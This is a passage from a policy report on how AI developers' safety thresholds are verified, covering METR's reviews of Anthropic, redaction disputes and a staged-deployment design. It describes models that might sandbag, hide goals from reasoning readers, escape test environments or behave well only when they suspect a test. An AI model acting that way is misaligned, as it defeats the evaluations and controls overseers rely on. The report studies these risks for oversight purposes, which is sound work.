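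The design has an advantage over a simple escape clause. A competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down can make that happen by showing that its own safeguards are strong. If several developers adopted similar promises, each could delay without fearing that the others would take advantage. Svensson's aid pool uses competition to make refusal easier, and these promises are meant to do the same through cooperation. But aid recipients report to one donor, whereas AI developers would have to show each other evidence they normally keep confidential.

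Later versions left this structure in place. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic may still pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the published policy when Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold. Meeting the threshold commits the company to ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development and closer testing of its models, but not to an automatic stop. The November statement also doesn't necessarily activate the appendix. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, although the company described that assessment as uncertain.

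More changes may follow. In October, the company published a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. As the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. This combined two conditions, the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, in one score. A medium score could describe a weak model or a dangerous one behind strong safeguards, so overestimating the safeguards would make the model look less dangerous.

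OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before a model with high capability is deployed, and also during development if the model has critical capability. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than that developer. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead starts with modest unilateral commitments, lower than OpenAI's, and adds to them if competitors are careful.

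Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed the capabilities that could pose severe risks but left the company to choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google would either pause deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. The company could therefore meet this commitment without pausing either one. A construction contract that let the lender either withhold payment or order another inspection would give the builder little reason to worry. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, which addresses some of the danger that remains when a developer doesn't release a model to the public.

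All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The differences in wording therefore matter less than they would in a loan agreement, which the other party can enforce in court.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract in which a verified capability changed who got paid. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license Microsoft some of its technology, but only from before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the two companies tried to turn this definition into one they could apply.

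The news site The Information reported in 2024 that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check profits more easily than intelligence, but a company might earn $100 billion from popular products that fall far short of the charter's definition of AGI, or build a system that meets it and earn much less.

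In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI would have gained by declaring its systems *more* capable than they were, because a favourable verdict would have ended its revenue payments. Under its safety framework, the same company can gain by finding its models *less* capable. The direction of a developer's bias depends on the threshold, so a verifier has to ask what the developer would gain or lose if that threshold were met. Microsoft also had a reason to challenge a false declaration, because it would have lost money. An if-then commitment usually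 has no other party with a similar incentive to challenge the developer's finding.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI said the new terms gave both companies greater certainty, and a fixed date is easier to plan around than a panel's decision. The two companies could drop the AGI test because they were the only parties to the agreement. A safety threshold that protects outsiders would need someone who can refuse such a change on their behalf.

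## What outside review of AI risk claims has shown

A developer that judges its own thresholds can still let outsiders check its reasoning. In an external review, an outside body with access to non-public information assesses the developer's claims about risk. The most detailed public record of such reviews is probably that of Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has examined Anthropic's claims repeatedly since October 2025, and in November 2026 it questioned the company's view that it had not yet crossed a threshold.

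### The review rules in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Section 3.6 of its policy requires a full external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

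The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is this heavily redacted. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is. If the company estimates that progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 and the threshold is 2, it has no duty to have that estimate reviewed. An amendment of 29 April 2026 partly addresses this by letting the Trust request a public or private review of any Risk Report. Anthropic can also invite reviewers voluntarily. It had not declared any model highly capable when METR did the reviews described here.

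Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI developers. Taken literally, this rule would still allow a team that gets 90% of its income from AI developers.

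The reviewer sees the whole report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce the risk and whether the public redactions are justified. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise both the report and the company's conduct. Section 3.6 leaves open who pays the reviewer and who can dismiss it, two of the five questions that determine a verifier's independence.

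The order of events matters more than any of these rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on both the risk assessment and the release, and they consider outside comments if any are available. They send the approved report to the board and the Trust, and the external reviewer receives it within a week after that. If they approve a report on 1 March and the board gets it the next day, the reviewer might receive it on 9 March and publish on 8 April, more than five weeks after the decision.

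By then, customers are already using many of the models in the report. The ordinary procedure doesn't require a release to wait for the review, and a bad review doesn't oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model. A construction lender, by contrast, gets its inspector's report before it pays. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but even then the reviewer would have no veto.

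A review can still influence the next decision. Anthropic wants the public and its employees to take outside judgements seriously, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The company calls outside review an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

### METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as poisoning its successors' training data, that contribute to a later catastrophe.

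METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It also sent the company a checklist of assumptions the argument seemed to depend on, and questioned staff in writing and on calls. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

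METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might be able to pursue a harmful goal without writing it down, so people reading its reasoning could miss the goal. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then trust it with less. METR replied that a model might do so to avoid attention while it waited for a better opportunity.

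The report improved during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of how much more computing went into training Opus 4, though it kept the figure secret. METR considered the redactions small and reasonable.

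In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reports that it saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how they differed.

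The next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. On 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If only ten people took part, that one answer would change the result by ten percentage points.

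METR also found that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The dispute later that year was about this kind of partial automation.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. If METR had reported only whether it agreed with the conclusion, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's evidence for it was inadequate.

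METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and published a second review that anticipated the changes. In this updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate. It recommended that people read its original review, which described the report as METR had received it. Reviewing only the corrected version would have made Anthropic's original reasoning look better than it was.

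Later that month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm there, for example by running without permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, explains how the study worked. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine private evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR asked whether the agents had the means, a motive and an opportunity to do harm. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work. That is a respectable sample, though a larger survey doesn't stop people from misjudging how much AI helps them.

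METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Studying several developers together also makes a reviewer somewhat less dependent on each one, because if three grant access and a fourth refuses, the refusal is easy to see.

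### The disputed doubling

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The company has to compare the pace with both what it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research.

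Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If a normal year multiplies capability by *g*, a year at *x* times the normal pace multiplies it by *gˣ*. A pace of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76-fold here, so a report just below the threshold can describe almost the same situation as one just above it.

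Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its models now scored too high on the best task-based tests for the results to be informative.

The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Given its own figure of 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

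The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. METR could discover this omission because it had read both versions, while the public had no way to do so.

On 5 November, METR published two papers. In the first, the review, METR called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, which is weaker than finding that they had. Under Anthropic's policy, automation need only be a *plausible* cause of a doubling, but the company must observe or expect the doubling itself.

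The second paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave METR's own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures, which compare the recent pace with earlier progress. For its overall judgement, METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

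| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index, since October 2025 | 1.9 | 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | No single figure | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |

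Treating the interval for Anthropic's index as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. This excludes uncertainty about which method to use. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. At 1.3 times the normal pace, a year would bring a 17-fold gain, and at three times the normal pace, a 729-fold gain.

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies would understate its progress. Which explanation is right matters because a true factor of 1.4 would be well short of the threshold.

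METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may differ.

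Private data affected the result as well as the wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one large jump and otherwise steady progress. With unreleased models included, progress looked more like a lasting acceleration, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9.

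Cotra (2026) wrote on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers leaned towards the opposite view. The two views may partly concern different dates, because a pace just below two in July could have been above it by November.

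According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, relying partly on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The timing suggests METR's work might have influenced the statement, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had already seen METR's findings when it decided what to redact, but its upcoming share sale gave it another reason to be frank, and its models were improving during the same period.

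The case shows that a reviewer with private access can find an important difference between what a company tells the public and what it believes internally, since METR found one and published it. The case is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic deliberately shaded its estimate. Auditors' readings in Gujarat looked suspicious because so many fell just below the legal limit, whereas a single estimate of 1.97 may be an honest one that happens to be close to two.

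The case also can't show whether METR was right about July. Telling 1.97 from 2 would require a margin of error of about 0.03, but the index interval extends about 0.65 either side of its midpoint. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, METR would need more than 400 times as much data, far more than the existing models can supply. A dispute this close to the line also doesn't show how either side would behave if Anthropic reported 1.2 and METR found 3, or if METR's finding would force Anthropic to stop selling its best model.

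### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, the critic SE Gyges published a post titled "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" The answer depends partly on the review, because METR's access and Anthropic's power over the text have varied a lot.

| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May: four-company study | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
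| 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and some testing by METR | Could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the result |
| 20 October: misalignment section of the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| 5 November: acceleration assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

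METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests on Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. A company that can edit a review can soften its findings, and readers can't see what was changed. METR at least disclosed the arrangement at the top of its summary.

The October terms gave Anthropic even more power, which it hardly used. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. But a veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if the company never uses it. A veto also wouldn't fit the rules for compulsory reviews, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

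In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October), Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators inside the company could examine the private evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wanted them to understand its systems almost as well as its own staff do. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

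These are good reasons, and they resemble the reasons for stationing examiners inside banks. Both arrangements carry the danger that reviewers grow too close to the institutions they review. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may find the operational requirement hard to meet, because it can't do this kind of work unless a developer gives it access.

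Access for the November assessment was broad but incomplete. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measures and staffing data. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. It spent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for 11 weeks, so it had to take many of Anthropic's figures on trust.

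Money is less of a problem. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, so METR had no fee to lose by reporting bad news. It did receive free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and used most of them for data analysis. METR also acknowledges receiving access and tokens from AI companies more generally. Donors could probably replace $50,000 worth of tokens for a review, but if the review needed $5 million worth, the developer's gift might decide whether it happened.

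Personal ties are harder to assess. Few people understand both advanced AI models and how safety tests can mislead, and many of them have probably worked together. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, helped METR develop if-then commitments and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The policy's conflict rules cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or former colleagues. Banning former colleagues might exclude many of the people best able to find a mistake. Disclosing the ties and adding a second reviewer from outside this circle would lose less expertise.

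METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it objected to the company's wording. But in both cases it agreed that the risk was low, so the record doesn't show how it would handle a finding that a popular model was dangerous.

Redaction is a more serious concern. METR could freely share its main conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing a faster way to build AI could also help careless developers.

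On 14 October, METR set out its approach to risk assessment, including its right to disclose whether a company had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. In the November assessment, it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't reproduce METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

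Suppose a reader with no prior opinion thinks METR judges AI risk claims correctly 80% of the time. If METR publishes only its conclusion, the reader can be no more than 80% confident in it, however strong the hidden evidence is. If METR publishes the evidence, other researchers can check it, and the reader may become much more confident or learn that METR was wrong. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. If the company also redacts the review, readers are again left with a conclusion they can't check.

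Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Lawmakers could read it in private and check METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. This would also give METR's assessment readers whom Anthropic had not chosen.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a problem that changing the terms would not solve. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider can simply confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a construction inspector, who knows what a finished foundation looks like, an AI evaluator often has to work out what would count as evidence before looking for it. This is a strong reason to publish the evidence, so that others can improve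 the method.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a fully independent evaluator may get misleading results if the model recognises the test. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model with that rate always behaved well when it suspected a test, only about 40 of 1,000 tests would provide any evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Evaluators can't assume that a model behaves the same way in both situations, though many may. They can make tests more realistic, look at records of ordinary use and study the model's internals, but all of this would be harder if the model had learned to hide its suspicion.

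## Designing capability-gated deployment

Under Anthropic's rules, an outside review can arrive weeks after the company has released the model. Capability-gated deployment, the closest thing in AI to paying in tranches, gives a review more influence because the developer widens access in steps and can't take the next one until tests show what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

### Five steps of access

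The developer's employees and any AI agents it runs internally usually use a new model first. The developer may then give access to selected testers, such as outside evaluators, and then to customers it has vetted. In a general service, anyone with an account can use the model, but it still runs on computers the developer controls. The last step is to publish the weights, which lets anyone run and change a copy.

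| Step | Can the developer take access back? | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, within minutes | Code, data and newer models that the model has helped to make |
| Selected testers | Yes | What the testers have learned about its weaknesses |
| Restricted customers | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's computers | Software flaws that customers have found with it |
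| General service | Yes, but many businesses may depend on it by then | Anything that millions of users have made with it |
| Published weights | No | Every downloaded copy |

The developer has to secure the weights before anybody uses the model, because someone who steals them can skip all the earlier steps. Withdrawal also becomes harder as access widens. Closing twenty testers' accounts causes little disruption, but withdrawing a general service could disrupt thousands of companies, which gives the developer a reason to keep it running even after a bad test result.

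### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news, so in February it published the weights of only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not have recalled any of these versions, and it had not named a test result that would stop it from releasing the next one. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

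From April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its Mythos models, to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and defenders used it to repair important programs. A restricted release like this can help even if rivals don't take part, because it gives defenders time to fix what they can before a competitor publishes a similar model.

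In June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions that use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

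This partly answers the objection that gates delay useful products. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most people could use the new model without noticing them. The case is weaker evidence that a gate will stop a dangerous release, because Anthropic designed the safeguards and judged for itself whether they were good enough. Even so, Johnson quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, fell short of its standard.

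### One model taken through the steps

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to break into well-defended computer systems. Before testing, the developer and a regulator agreed to count the model as dangerous if it can break into at least 20% of such systems. At every step, a public body assigns the verifier at random and pays it from a fund that all large developers contribute to. The verifier has full access to the model and the developer's records. Other evaluators repeat a sample of its tests, and a new lead verifier takes over every two years.

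The model starts in a sealed network, where only a small team can use it. The verifier has it attack 50 practice systems, and it breaks into eight. That is 16%, but with so few systems the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 29%. Because the result is uncertain, the design treats it as crossing the threshold. The model would have counted as safe only if it had broken into four systems or fewer.

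The first safeguard test checks whether the model can escape the network or use passwords nobody gave it, and whether a hired team can steal the weights. If the result is unclear, the model stays sealed. An independent committee of the company's board can refuse wider internal use, or later order staff to cut the model off from company systems. Staff also record the code and training data the model produces, so they can check this output if they have to withdraw the model.

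Rules that apply only to releases would not cover this first step. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Anthropic later limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, which suggests that internal gates are practical.

Next, twenty outside specialists get access for a month. They repeat the capability test with better software tools and a larger computing budget, which may let the model do much more. They also make 300 serious attempts to get forbidden help from the version with safeguards. If none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%, assuming real attackers are no more skilled than the testers. If some attempts partly succeed, the result is uncertain. The developer then improves the safeguards, and the testers make 300 new attempts, so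 the developer can't pass by fixing only the failures already found. The verifier can refuse the next step, and the developer can close the testers' accounts at any time.

A hundred organisations that maintain important software then get access for 90 days. The verifier compares what they achieve with the earlier test results. If the organisations break into far more than the tests predicted, the capability test was too easy and the verifier has to replace it. To test the safeguards, the verifier also checks a random sample of customers' records for signs that someone is attacking others or sharing an account. If the evidence is unclear, current customers keep their access but no new ones can join. Access ends automatically after the 90 days unless it is renewed, and the verifier can refuse to renew it.

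For a general service, the capability test covers the version the public will use, including attempts to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Testers make 3,000 attempts to defeat the safeguards. If all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.1%, but if criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, as many as 100 could still succeed, so the developer also has to detect and ban people who keep trying. If the results are unclear, the model stays available only to restricted customers. A government regulator can refuse the public release, because most potential victims are neither customers nor shareholders. The developer keeps the previous model running so that it can move customers back if the new one is withdrawn. Like a performance bond, this makes it easier to refuse.

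Waiting has costs too. Suppose another month of restricted use would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. Waiting would then prevent $500 million of expected damage, so it is worthwhile. If the chance were 1%, waiting would prevent only $100 million of expected damage, and the regulator should allow the release.

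Two separately assigned verifiers and the regulator must all agree before the developer can publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away, so no safeguard test can justify this step. The verifiers have to show that the model is clearly below the threshold even after skilled people have retrained it for hacking. This model, with eight successes out of 50, does not meet that standard. Nobody can withdraw the weights after publication, so an uncertain result means refusal. The developer can apply again once defenders have fixed the kinds of flaws the model exploits, or if equally capable models are already public. In the second case, the regulator should test the public models itself, since the developer has a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

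| Choice in the design | Field it comes from | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the verifier, a fund pays it and others repeat some tests | Pollution audits | Strong for factories, from a randomised experiment, but untested on AI developers |
| Every developer knows that an outside review is certain | Village roads in aid | Strong over the short run, from a randomised experiment |
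| Access starts small and widens in steps | Venture capital | Moderate, from theory and studies of past contracts |
| A new lead verifier takes over regularly | Banking | Moderate, from studies of loan officers and bank supervisors |
| Access ends unless the verifier renews it | Construction lending | Weak: long practice, but no controlled comparison |
| The previous model stays in service | Construction bonds | Weak: an analogy |
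| An uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold | AI developers' policies | Weak: Anthropic has required a similar safety margin, but nobody has compared outcomes |
| Several parties must agree before publication | Bank controls on loan payments | Weak: common practice |

The capability test will also become outdated. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how METR spent months creating research tasks that take people a full working day. Models already did about as well on these tasks as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that thresholds might have to rely on other evidence, such as how people use a model or reports of incidents. In this design, each test expires after six months unless the regulator renews it, and a model with no valid test counts as over the threshold. This gives developers a reason to help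 build harder tests, but the regulator decides whether to accept them.

### What the verifier should check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes reviews that establish whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. This is narrower than an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation control the risk well enough. If a framework requires only "testing before release", a developer can comply by running a very easy test.

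A compliance review works best for precise promises, such as a 14-day waiting period. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warn that they could raise costs, leak confidential information and damage the company's reputation. They suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a developer could start with a minimalist one. They also consider how findings could guide decisions about development and deployment. In the design above, the developer would have to correct any serious breach before taking the next step.

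*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader check. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices, including its internal use of models, against outside standards. Four assurance levels would indicate how much confidence readers can have in an audit.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
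|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to model versions and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, with deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
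| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and staff | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

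Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already audit at the first level and might be ready for the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only with heavy investment. For the design above, the first level seems enough for selected testers and the second for a general service. Publishing the weights of a potentially dangerous model arguably calls for the third, and if nobody can provide that yet, the regulator has another reason to refuse permission.

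Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one system can mislead people about the whole company. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so an auditor who finds that Fable 5.1 refuses to help with hacking has learned little about what Mythos 5.1 will do. A company may also have more dangerous models that only its employees use.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a smaller role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessment: confirming a developer's work, testing its claims by other methods, and providing skills or staff it lacks. It recommends extra checks for results close to a threshold, which is sensible because a small error there can change the decision. But it leaves the timing and depth of the assessment to the developer and treats outside assessment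 as a complement to internal work. A developer's staff know its systems best, but the developer shouldn't decide alone whether a result is close enough to a threshold to need checking.

Both proposals face a shortage of qualified verifiers, which the Forum acknowledges. Suppose ten teams can each do four reviews a year, and six developers each produce five major models. Reviewing all 30 models at all five steps would take 150 reviews, but the teams can do only 40. They could review each model once, before wider internal use, and save the other ten reviews for models close to a threshold or about to have their weights published. Less intensive checks of records would have to cover the remaining steps.

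Demand for external auditors is about to rise. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. A company in a hurry may choose whichever auditor is available, or one it expects to be easy to work with.

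### Who should be able to refuse

The developer can act fastest and knows the most about its model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes block its own release. But a developer loses sales when it does this, and it bears only part of the damage if a released model causes a catastrophe.

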